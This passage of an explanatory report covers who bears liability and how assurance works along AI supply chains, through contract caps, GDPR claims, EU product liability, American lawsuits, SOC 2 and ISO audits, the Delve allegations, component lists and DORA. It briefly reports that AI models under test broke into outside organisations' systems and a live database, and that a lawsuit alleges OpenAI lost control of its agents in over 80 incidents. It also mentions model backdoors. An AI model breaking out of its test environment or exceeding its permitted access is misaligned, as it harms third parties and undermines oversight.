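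The outsider also depends on the provider or tester to learn what happened. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third. In the most serious case, the models got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. If such a database held Europeans' personal data, its owner might have to report the breach, and would need the test records to work out what the model had seen. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share such records, but its proposal concerns the companies that take part in evaluations, not the outsider.

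### Outside auditors for AI companies

The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor could ask whether a provider checks its testers' environments. Such a check might have caught the open connection.

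It is unclear whether these commitments cover auditors' own subcontractors. An auditor without cyberattack specialists might hire a company like Irregular, which would put the test one contract further from the provider. Four of the six companies had models in the incidents linked to Irregular, and if they all chose the same auditor, they would share its mistakes too. Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could require each company to find out who performs its tests and require auditors to name their subcontractors. Even then, an audit report has limits as evidence about a supplier further down the chain.

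## Who pays when something goes wrong several suppliers down?

If a thief copies the clinic's transcripts from the inference host, or the notes tool records a made-up dose and a patient takes it, the company at fault may be one the clinic has never dealt with. A company that has lost money can claim under its contract, but only from the next company in the chain. Under data protection law, people whose data leaked can claim from any company responsible for the leak. Under product liability law, an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective product and sometimes from the maker of one of its parts. These three routes cover different losses, so patients can be compensated while the clinic is left with large losses.

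### Claims under a contract

All the figures in this example are invented, and the developer buys from the host without an aggregator. A breach at the host costs the clinic €2 million in investigation, legal advice, letters to patients and weeks without the tool. The clinic's contract caps the developer's liability at €400,000, and the developer's contract with the host caps the host's at €30,000.

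| Company | Cost before any recovery | Recovers | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | €2,000,000 | €400,000 from the developer | €1,600,000 |
| Developer | €400,000 | €30,000 from the host | €370,000 |
| Host | €30,000 | Nothing | €30,000 |

The host caused the whole loss and pays 1.5% of it, while the clinic pays 80%.

A better contract between the developer and the host wouldn't help the clinic. If the host accepted unlimited liability, the developer could still claim only its own loss, the €400,000 it paid the clinic. The host would end up paying that €400,000, the developer would recover everything it paid, and the clinic would still bear €1.6 million. So the cap in the clinic's contract also protects the host, which never signed it. An aggregator between the developer and the host would add a third cap, and the host could never owe more than the smallest of the three.

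The clinic could try to negotiate the cap out of its contract. The developer would then owe €2 million and recover €30,000, which might bankrupt a small company and leave the clinic to split the remaining assets with other creditors.

Suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. The developer pays the host €30,000 a year, so that would be the host's cap. A host that accepted a €2 million risk would have to charge much more. Contracts also often exclude indirect losses such as lost income, so part of the clinic's €2 million might not count towards the claim. But some contracts set a higher cap for data breaches, and many legal systems don't let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing.

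The cap often also limits the developer's liability for the host under Article 28(4) of the GDPR. The European Commission's clauses for data transfers leave less room for this because they make each party liable to the other for breaking them. Under the Commission's guidance, a cap elsewhere in the contract must not undermine that liability.

An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Large model providers commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that wouldn't help with stolen transcripts. A clinic would want the developer's indemnity to cover patients' claims, and would need to check whether it falls under the €400,000 cap or comes on top of it.

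### Claims under data protection law

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation from the controller or processor responsible. If several companies took part in the same processing and share responsibility for the damage, each is liable for all of it. A patient can therefore sue the clinic, whose name they know, and leave it to find the host.

A company that has paid in full can then recover from the others the amounts that match their shares of responsibility. Suppose the thief took the records of 20,000 patients and a court awards each patient €100, for a total of €2 million. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 in a 2024 case over data scraped from Facebook, and a court might well award more for medical consultations. The clinic pays, and a court later attributes 70% of the responsibility to the host, 20% to the developer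 and 10% to the clinic (these shares are also invented).

| Company | Final cost of a €2 million loss by contract | Final cost of a €2 million award under Article 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | €1,600,000 | €200,000 |
| Developer | €370,000 | €400,000 |
| Host | €30,000 | €1,400,000 |

The difference arises because Article 82 gives the clinic a claim against a company it has no contract with. The host agreed its €30,000 cap with the developer, so the cap shouldn't bind the clinic. It is less clear whether the clinic's own €400,000 cap would limit its Article 82 claim against the developer, and the EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this.

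The clinic also bears the risk that the others can't pay. If the host went bankrupt, the clinic would bear its own 10% and the host's 70%, or €1.6 million, the same amount it would have lost by contract. It could try to recover the host's share from the developer under Article 28(4), but the cap would probably apply again.

A controller escapes liability only by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. A processor can use the same defence, and it is liable only if it broke the duties the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. A host that left a server open has broken its own duty to keep data secure. A cloud host that supplied working, properly secured machines could probably show that it wasn't responsible. The company that trained an open-weight model never handled the transcripts, so Article 82 doesn't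 apply to it.

The Court of Justice has filled in most of the rest since 2023:

- A breach of the rules isn't enough. The claimant must prove damage and a causal link, but the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The court decided this in a case against the Austrian postal service, separate from the one about recipients' names.
- Fear that somebody will misuse stolen data can count as damage. Hackers had published data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, and that the involvement of criminals did not by itself excuse it.
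- A purely hypothetical risk doesn't count. A German electronics shop had given one customer's paperwork to another, and staff got it back within about half an hour, before anyone had read it.
- A controller can't escape by showing that an employee ignored its instructions. The ruling concerned staff, but a clinic that simply blamed its processor would probably fare no better.
- Compensation makes good the damage and doesn't punish. A company that was grossly careless owes the patient no more than one that made a small mistake.

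Few patients would go to court for €100, so claims this small depend largely on consumer groups that can sue on behalf of many people. The clinic's own €2 million loss probably isn't covered by Article 82, which is meant to protect the people the data describe.

### Claims for a defective product

The notes tool could physically harm a patient without a data breach. The patient's best claim may then be under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the date as 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 moved it a day earlier.

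The old rules still cover products already on sale. However, the recitals (introductory explanations) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat a product substantially changed by a software update as newly placed on the market. A notes tool sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules when its developer adds a major feature.

Software counts as a product, whether the customer runs it locally or uses it over the internet. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

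Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. Leaked transcripts, discrimination and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own, so the clinic can't claim its €2 million and the patients can't claim for the theft.

The Product Liability Directive is much more useful to a patient harmed by a dose that the software invented. The developer would probably point to its warning that doctors must check every note, but under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A doctor who overlooked the error might also be liable, but under Article 13 that does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer's better argument is that information isn't a product, because the recitals exclude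 the content of digital files. The patient would reply that the claim concerns the software, which is a product even if the note it wrote is not. The patient's argument seems stronger, since the recitals cover damage that AI systems cause through their operation.

The patient may also struggle to prove what went wrong inside the model. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the recitals, a person suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works.

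### Is a model reached over the internet a component?

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product, so the patient might also claim against the company that supplied the model. This depends on whether the model counts as a component if the developer never installs it and only sends it text.

The definitions suggest that the model is a component of the notes tool. A component can be intangible, and the term includes a "related service", a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one or more of its functions. The notes tool can't write notes without the model. The service must also be within the manufacturer's control, which it is when the manufacturer authorises or consents to its supply. The developer met that condition by choosing the model. If the developer's aggregator picks a different host for each request, the developer has probably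 consented to that too by leaving the default routing on.

The Directive may not make the provider of a hosted model liable as a component manufacturer. Article 4 lists "a provider of a related service" separately from the manufacturer of a component, but Article 8, which sets out who is liable, doesn't mention providers of related services, so a court would have to accept that whoever provides a service is the manufacturer of that component. The recitals also mention AI systems but not models. Still, a reading that covered a copy of a model on the developer's server but not the same model behind an interface would conflict with the Directive's rule that the way a company supplies software makes no difference.

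Even if the model is a component, Article 11(1)(f) exempts its provider from liability if the defect comes from the design of the product or from instructions given by the product's manufacturer. A provider could argue that its model was a general writing tool and that the developer should have added a check on doses. Much would depend on whether the provider had advertised the model for medical work. The developer has no matching defence. It is liable to the patient for defects in every component within its control, and if the provider changes the model after the tool goes on sale, the developer can't argue that the defect appeared later.

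The Directive covers cases where no liable company established in the EU can be identified. The patient can then ask the distributor that supplied the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within one month becomes liable itself. The patient's three-year limit for starting a claim begins only once they know, or should know, which company is liable, but the right to claim normally ends after ten years regardless.

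Neither a contract nor national law can cap what these companies owe the patient. If the developer compensates the patient and then claims from the model provider, however, national law governs that claim, and the €30,000 cap could well apply. The patient is paid whether or not the cap applies, provided the developer has the money.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It concerned claims based on fault, where the victim must show that somebody acted wrongly. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. Both businesses and individuals could have used it, and it would have covered any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination.

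The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so 27 national systems still govern claims based on fault. The clinic would have to persuade a court that a host it had no contract with owed it a duty of care. Courts in countries such as Ireland are reluctant to accept that when the only harm is financial. The proposal would have helped the clinic prove fault and causation, but it wouldn't have created a duty where national law recognises none.

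### American cases against vendors and suppliers

So far, American courts have addressed how far liability reaches up the chain mainly in rulings on whether a case may go ahead.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools, which many employers use to screen applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. American employment law mostly regulates employers, and Workday wasn't the one hiring. The federal court in northern California rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

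In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs only had to allege one common policy, which was the use of Workday's system to score, sort or screen applicants. A vendor that serves thousands of employers can therefore face one large case instead of thousands of small ones.

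A ruling of 22 June 2026 went further under California's employment law. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. The court disagreed and held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. An applicant would not have to win against the employer first, and could sue while living outside California if Workday ran the tools from within the state.

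The case had not reached trial by then, and no court had decided whether the tools discriminate. HR Dive reports that Workday has also argued that the federal age law does not let applicants sue over practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. Two federal appeals courts have held the same. In May 2026 the plaintiffs lost an important dispute over evidence when the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, which lawyers had selected and used. The court found that lawyer-client privilege protected the data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

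The agent theory probably covers only the company that does the delegated job. If Workday bought a general language model from another company, no employer would have delegated any hiring decision to the model's maker.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested liability one step further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued Google, arguing that it had made a component part of the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports her allegations that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, and had partnered with Character Technologies. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* adds the allegation that Google had provided infrastructure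 essential to building and running the app.

In May 2025 the judge allowed the claim against Google to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether Google was responsible. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

No court will decide who was right unless someone reopens the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement includes Character.AI's founders and that the defendants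 settled four other cases.

Garcia's theory would not easily apply to an ordinary model provider. Under American law, the maker of a component that is not itself defective is generally liable for a defective product only if it played a substantial part in integrating the component. Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. A provider that sells the same interface to everyone and has never heard of the notes developer would have a much stronger defence.

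California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, in a case that doesn't depend on a supply contract or a sale. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. If a court accepts the nuisance claim, a company could be held responsible for harm to people who never used its products, regardless of its contracts.

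OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money improperly obtained, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state names two defendants and alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If each incident counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached, which could make the total far larger. Either way, the penalties would go to public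 funds, and Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its costs.

Apart from OpenAI, the complaint names only "Does 1–100", placeholders that California could use to add another company later if it turned out to share responsibility.

### Should the company with the most control pay?

The usual argument for making the company with the most control pay is that it can prevent the harm most cheaply, and will spend money on prevention only if the harm costs it something. Extend the invented contract example to a host with 20 customers like the developer, each serving one clinic. A breach would cost the clinics €40 million, and the host would owe its customers at most €600,000. If the chance of a breach is 1% a year, and extra security costing €100,000 a year would remove it, the spending prevents an expected €400,000 of losses each year. But only €6,000 of that would have been the host's.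 A host that thought only about its contracts would not buy the security, although everyone together would be better off if it did. (Hosts also worry about losing customers, which liability figures leave out.)

It can be hard to say who has the most control, though. The host clearly controls its own servers. But for the invented dose, the model provider controls the training, the developer chooses the model and how to check its output, and the doctor controls the final note. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the companies adapting a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its maker, yet they customise it in the setting where the harm happens.

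Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company that knows its AI agents are unpredictable can't use that as an excuse, because the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. They are more doubtful about strict liability (liability without fault) for companies that deploy agents. If those companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk, they may not use agents at all.

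The most serious objection to liability further up the chain concerns open models and small suppliers. A company that publishes its weights for free earns nothing from the notes developer and can't raise its price to cover the risk. It also can't see what the developer does with the model or recall a faulty copy. If it had to pay for injuries, it might stop publishing, and developers would depend even more on the few large companies that could afford the liability. This objection conflicts less with the control argument than it seems to, because the maker of an open model has very little control after publication.

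The Directive mostly accommodates the objection. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the defects. A manufacturer can also agree not to seek repayment from a small software maker whose component it uses, though the injured person can still sue both. The open-source exemption is harder to apply to a large company that gives model weights away to attract customers to its paid services. Publishing on an open repository doesn't count as commercial supply unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity, and the Directive doesn't settle whether this kind of promotion is one.

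Protecting the maker of the weights leaves the notes developer to pay alone. The developer may be a small company itself, and its liability for a patient's injury is unlimited. The Directive allows EU countries to compensate victims through special schemes if the developer goes bankrupt, but it doesn't require these schemes or require the developer to carry insurance. Before it signs, the clinic should ask to see the developer's insurance policy and check that it covers errors by bought-in models. Insurance may matter more than the contract's liability cap, because a developer with €50,000 in the bank can't pay €400,000, even if the contract requires it to.

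## What do audits, certificates and component lists prove about deeper suppliers?

Insurance pays only after a loss, so before signing, the clinic will also want evidence that the developer and the companies below it protect the transcripts. Under European law, the clinic is expected to verify their guarantees. Few clinics can inspect a data centre, so most rely on inspections by others. Software suppliers usually offer a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate or both.

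### How a SOC 2 report treats suppliers

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A control is a safeguard, such as cancelling a former employee's access within a day. Every examination covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

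The company also chooses how the audit covers the suppliers it depends on. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests and gives an opinion on the controls at both the company and the supplier, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the supplier out. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, the company must still describe what the supplier does for it and list the types of control it expects the supplier to have. The examination does not include testing those controls.

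Most companies carve their suppliers out of their audits. Lorraine's help page for users of compliance software, *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, describes the inclusive method as "not commonly used". One reason is that it needs the supplier's cooperation. Schellman, an audit firm, advises carving out a supplier whose full cooperation isn't assured. Linford & Co, another audit firm, describes a financial start-up that wanted an inclusive report to show customers its whole service. The start-up's cloud provider did not support outside testing, and the provider's own SOC report was too general to rely on. The start-up had to switch to the carve-out method partway through and monitor the provider more closely itself.

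The carve-out method is sensible within limits. A cloud company with thousands of customers can't admit thousands of auditors, so it commissions one report and shares it with every customer. This works if each customer reads the report and checks that the controls it has assumed are in place. One of the SOC 2 criteria, CC 9.2, covers how a company manages its vendors, so the auditor should notice a developer that never looks at its suppliers' reports. But this tests how well the developer checks the aggregator and doesn't cover how well the aggregator checks its hosts.

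This kind of report allows carving out, but not all audits do. The AICPA has a separate examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. According to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022), management is responsible for all the controls in that programme and cannot carve any out.

### A control that nobody tested

Suppose every company in the clinic's chain has a clean Type 2 report, and each report carves out the company below. The clinic wants to know whether anyone deletes a transcript that the inference host has written to disk.

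| Company | What its auditor tested | Who it expects to delete the host's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Security and confidentiality, including deletion on its own systems | The aggregator |
| Aggregator | Security of its own systems | The inference host |
| Inference host | Security only | Not covered, because disposal of confidential data belongs to the confidentiality criteria |
| Cloud host | Security and confidentiality of its data centres | The inference host, as the customer who controls the disk |

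Two companies expect the host to delete the transcript, one expects the aggregator to make sure this happens, and the host's auditor did not check whether it does. All four reports are accurate, but someone who read only the developer's report would see deletion listed as a control that the aggregator is expected to have, and might find that reassuring.

Someone who compared the four reports could find the gap in an afternoon. The clinic probably can't, because SOC 2 reports are restricted. A company normally shares its report with its own customers and prospects under a confidentiality agreement, and the clinic is not the host's customer. The developer could ask the aggregator for the hosts' reports, but with default routing there may be a dozen hosts, some with no report. The reports may also cover different periods. If the developer's report covers a year that ended in June and the host's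 covers one that ended the previous December, neither covers a transcript recorded the following November.

### What ISO certificates add

ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for management systems, the policies and routines a company uses to handle information security (ISO 27001) or AI (ISO 42001). An accredited body audits the company, issues a three-year certificate and returns annually for a smaller check. ISO 27001 includes controls for setting security requirements in supplier contracts, managing risks in the technology supply chain and monitoring changes in suppliers' services. ISO 42001 asks a company to allocate responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers, and to have a process for making sure that suppliers' work fits its own approach to responsible AI.

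The auditor of the notes developer would therefore check that it has a procedure for choosing an aggregator and follows it. The auditor wouldn't visit the aggregator and would have no reason to visit the host. An ISO 27001 certificate is also less informative than a SOC 2 report, which lists each control with the test and its result. The certificate names the company and the scope, which can be narrow. A host could certify its head office and leave out the machines that answer requests. ISO 27001 requires a "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others, and a clinic that gets a certificate should ask for this statement as well.

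ISO 42001 certifies how a company manages AI, not the models it builds. A certified developer may still sell a tool that invents drug doses, provided the developer has assessed that risk and follows its own process for dealing with it.

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council report, Sherman (2025) found that existing security measures such as access controls, encryption and continuous monitoring can reduce many of the risks to AI data. Sherman identified two clear exceptions: poisoned training data, and hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model for later use. For example, an auditor who confirms that a host encrypts its copy of the weights still doesn't know whether someone tampered with the model before the host downloaded it.

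### The Delve allegations

All of this assumes that the auditor did the tests. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the start-up Delve of faking compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. DeepDelver alleged that Delve produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which cooperative audit firms then approved.

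IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises evidence from a leaked spreadsheet of clients' audit reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical boilerplate with the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports contained identical auditor's conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. DeepDelver also alleged that some conclusions existed before the observation period ended, and that controls passed despite missing evidence on matters such as access reviews and incident response.

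Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied this and said the company doesn't issue reports, since independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the reports. It attributed the similar wording to standard frameworks and to templates that auditors supplied, and described Delve's pre-filled board minutes and policies as starting points for customers to edit. Its chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* for falling short during rapid growth. He also blamed a "coordinated, targeted cyberattack" by someone who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen company data.

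Identical wording is weaker evidence than it might seem from the numbers. Auditors' opinions follow model language from the AICPA, so two honest firms that use the same template will repeat the same missing word. Conclusions written before the testing was finished would be much more serious, because a shared template wouldn't explain them. This is possible under Delve's own account, in which customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. The drafts may be harmless, since the client company is supposed to write the part of a SOC 2 report that describes its system, but an outsider can't tell without seeing them.

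Kaushik's account of the theft doesn't refute the allegations, and it partly supports them. He identified the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own audit-tracking file, which makes it harder to dismiss as invented, though he considered the data taken out of context. The changes he announced also addressed the main complaint. Delve removed audit firms that did not meet its standards, stopped all automation that touched audit work, and offered every active customer a free new audit. According to a timeline published by Infinity Compliance, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, one of Delve's backers, parted ways with Delve in early April. The central allegation, that auditors signed conclusions without testing, remains unproven.

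Scape, a Delve customer, told its clients in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed and that the only question was whether Delve had properly verified them. Scape can know whether its own controls exist, but its clients have only its word for it, and they had wanted an auditor's report so they wouldn't have to rely on that.

A company two links up is worse off, because one report can become evidence for the next. Suppose the inference host's report is worthless. The aggregator collects it, as its vendor procedure requires. The aggregator's auditor checks that the aggregator has collected its suppliers' reports and passes that control. The developer then relies on the aggregator's report, which an honest auditor signed after doing the proper tests. The clinic reads the developer's report and doesn't see the worthless one two documents back.

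A buyer might have noticed little wrong with LiteLLM, the library that attackers used to spread malware in March 2026. TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's enterprise page advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. It also reported, citing TechCrunch, that the compliance platform Delve had handled the earlier certification. There is no evidence that better auditing would have stopped the malware, which got in through a security scanner. LiteLLM nevertheless restarted its certification with Vanta, another compliance platform, and Dholakia promised in *LiteLLM + Vanta* to find independent auditors. An updated SOC 2 Type 2 report is now available.

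The AICPA had already been watching firms that produce many SOC 2 reports with such platforms. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics, complained that some firms rely too heavily on the software and apply too little judgment of their own. Accounting firms review one another's work, and the AICPA planned to oversee reviews involving SOC 2 more closely from June 2026, according to CertPro. This should help with careless auditors, but a clinic will benefit only as new reports replace old ones.

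IANS suggests some easier checks. A customer can look up whether the audit firm is licensed, and ask how many clients it audits in a year and what it received from the compliance platform and when. A developer could ask its aggregator the same questions about the hosts' auditors.

### Lists of what is inside an AI product

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The two main open formats both support this. CycloneDX has had fields for machine-learning models since 2023, including the model's task, architecture, training datasets, performance figures and known limitations. SPDX added AI and dataset profiles in 2024, with entries for training, safety risk assessment, energy use and whether the model used sensitive personal information.

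Component lists would have been most useful in the LiteLLM attack. A company with an up-to-date SBOM could have searched all its products for the malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, in minutes. Subprocessor lists would not have helped companies that had installed the library themselves, because those companies sent no data to its developers.

Governments have mostly encouraged component lists for AI without requiring them. In August 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA published draft minimum contents for software bills of materials (SBOMs), which would have to list components of components as well as the top layer. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule that made federal agencies collect standard security statements from software makers, and let each agency decide what to ask for, including whether to ask for SBOMs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require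 manufacturers to draw up an SBOM from December 2027, but it need only cover top-level dependencies and they need not publish it.

A component list works best for something that stays the same once a developer has installed it. The clinic's developer could fill in the entries for an open-weight model fairly well. For a closed model that it reaches over the internet, it would struggle:

| Entry | Open-weight model | Closed model reached over the internet |
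|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact release | The provider's name for it, which may point to a newer model next month |
| Hash (a code calculated from the file, which changes if the file does) | Anyone with the weights can calculate it | Only the provider can |
| Download location, which SPDX requires for a model | A public repository | None |
| Training data | What the maker has published | What the provider discloses |
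| Company running the model | The host, which may change between requests | The provider or a cloud company |

Some providers sell dated versions of a model that they promise not to change, so a developer who uses one can at least record a name that identifies a particular version. The provider may still change the filters and hidden instructions around it. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses such changes more directly than any component list does. It asks companies that operate AI systems to tell users before updating a model, and asks model developers to offer versioned interfaces so that customers can test a change before they have to accept it.

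The evidence in the open-weight column is also incomplete. The hash identifies the file that the developer intended the host to run, but it doesn't show that the host runs that file, or runs it at full precision. He, Wen and colleagues measured the same models on different hosts and showed how much the copies vary. Checking what a host actually runs takes technical evidence from the machine itself.

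CycloneDX can also describe an outside service, including its provider, its internet address and the kinds of data that flow to it. A developer could record in one file that patients' transcripts go to a named aggregator and then to a named host, but developers often lack this information. In the survey by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of the 18 respondents (about 14 people) reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain.

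### What European banks must do

The strictest rules on passing duties down a supply chain apply to European finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has covered banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If a bank in Dublin used a chain like the clinic's to screen payments for fraud, the screening would count under DORA as a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law.

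The bank must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. For services that support critical functions, it must also list the subcontractors that effectively underpin those services, each with an identification code and a rank. The developer would have rank 1, the aggregator 2, the host 3 and the cloud host 4. The company that trained an open-weight model wouldn't appear, because it provides no service. The bank's national regulator can demand the register, and the EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the collected registers to see which suppliers the whole sector depends on. No comparable register exists for health care or for AI products generally.

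Detailed rules on subcontracting followed in July 2025. The bank must assess a subcontractor's risks before letting the developer use it for a critical function, and its contract with the developer must specify which parts the developer may subcontract. Subcontractors must give the bank and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection that the developer gives. The developer must announce material changes in advance, and may make them only once the bank has approved them or let the deadline pass without objecting. If the developer makes a change despite an objection, the bank may end the contract.

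Under DORA, a supplier has to wait until the customer's time to object runs out before it brings in a new subprocessor. That is better for the customer than what AI suppliers offer. Google, for example, lets a new subprocessor start before that time is up.

Even so, the EU dropped a proposed requirement for customers to monitor all the subcontractors behind a critical service. The supervisory authorities had included an article on this in their draft, but the European Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it exceeded what DORA had authorised them to write, and they accepted its removal. The bank still has to satisfy itself that the developer can identify the subcontractors in the chain.

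DORA also lets European authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was mainly an AI model company. The supervisors can demand documents, inspect suppliers and recommend changes, such as not using a particular subcontractor. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It can't be fined for rejecting a recommendation, but the authorities can publish the refusal, and as a last resort national regulators can make banks stop using the service.

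### How much of this would suit AI chains?

The register would transfer most easily. It lists names and ranks, which the EDPB already expects controllers to have, in a form that a regulator can search. When Fireworks AI discovered its breaches in October 2026, a regulator with such a register could have seen the same day which companies depended on it.

The rule that changes must wait would be harder to apply to aggregators, since they sell the ability to switch between hosts. A developer could still comply by agreeing a fixed set of approved hosts with its customer and restricting the aggregator to them. The developer would lose some savings and some protection against outages, which seems reasonable for medical records but not for a tool that suggests recipes. DORA similarly reserves its heavier duties for critical functions.

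Direct supervision suits the large model providers and cloud companies that many chains depend on, but it wouldn't reach the companies that leaked prompts in 2026. DORA's authorities choose suppliers that firms would struggle to replace and whose failure would disrupt the financial system. Customers can replace an inference host within minutes, so few hosts would ever qualify, however many confidential prompts they receive. DORA is mainly meant to keep services running, and a clinic worried about secrecy would need different criteria, such as how much sensitive text a company handles.

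DORA also relies on a specialist regulator and on customers with compliance departments. A clinic has neither the staff to assess four suppliers nor the bargaining power to get inspection rights from them. Copying the rules without these institutions would probably produce many supplier records that nobody reads.

### Auditing the whole chain at once

Sharma and Molamohammadi propose end-to-end audits of hiring software, which would examine the finished product together with all the components it relies on. They also propose continuous monitoring and documentation along the whole chain. They argue that auditing single tools is not enough. New York's law requires an audit of "the automated tool", but it is unclear what that covers when a CV reader, a ranking program and an employer's cut-off work together. The law also requires only one audit a year, although vendors continually retrain and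 update their programs, and there is no guidance on which changes call for a new audit.

The obvious objection to end-to-end audits is their cost. Suppose 1,000 AI products each depend on four suppliers, all drawn from the same 40 companies. Auditing each product separately would require 4,000 supplier inspections a year, an average of 100 per supplier. If each supplier were inspected once and shared the results, there would be only 40. This is a strong argument for the carve-out.

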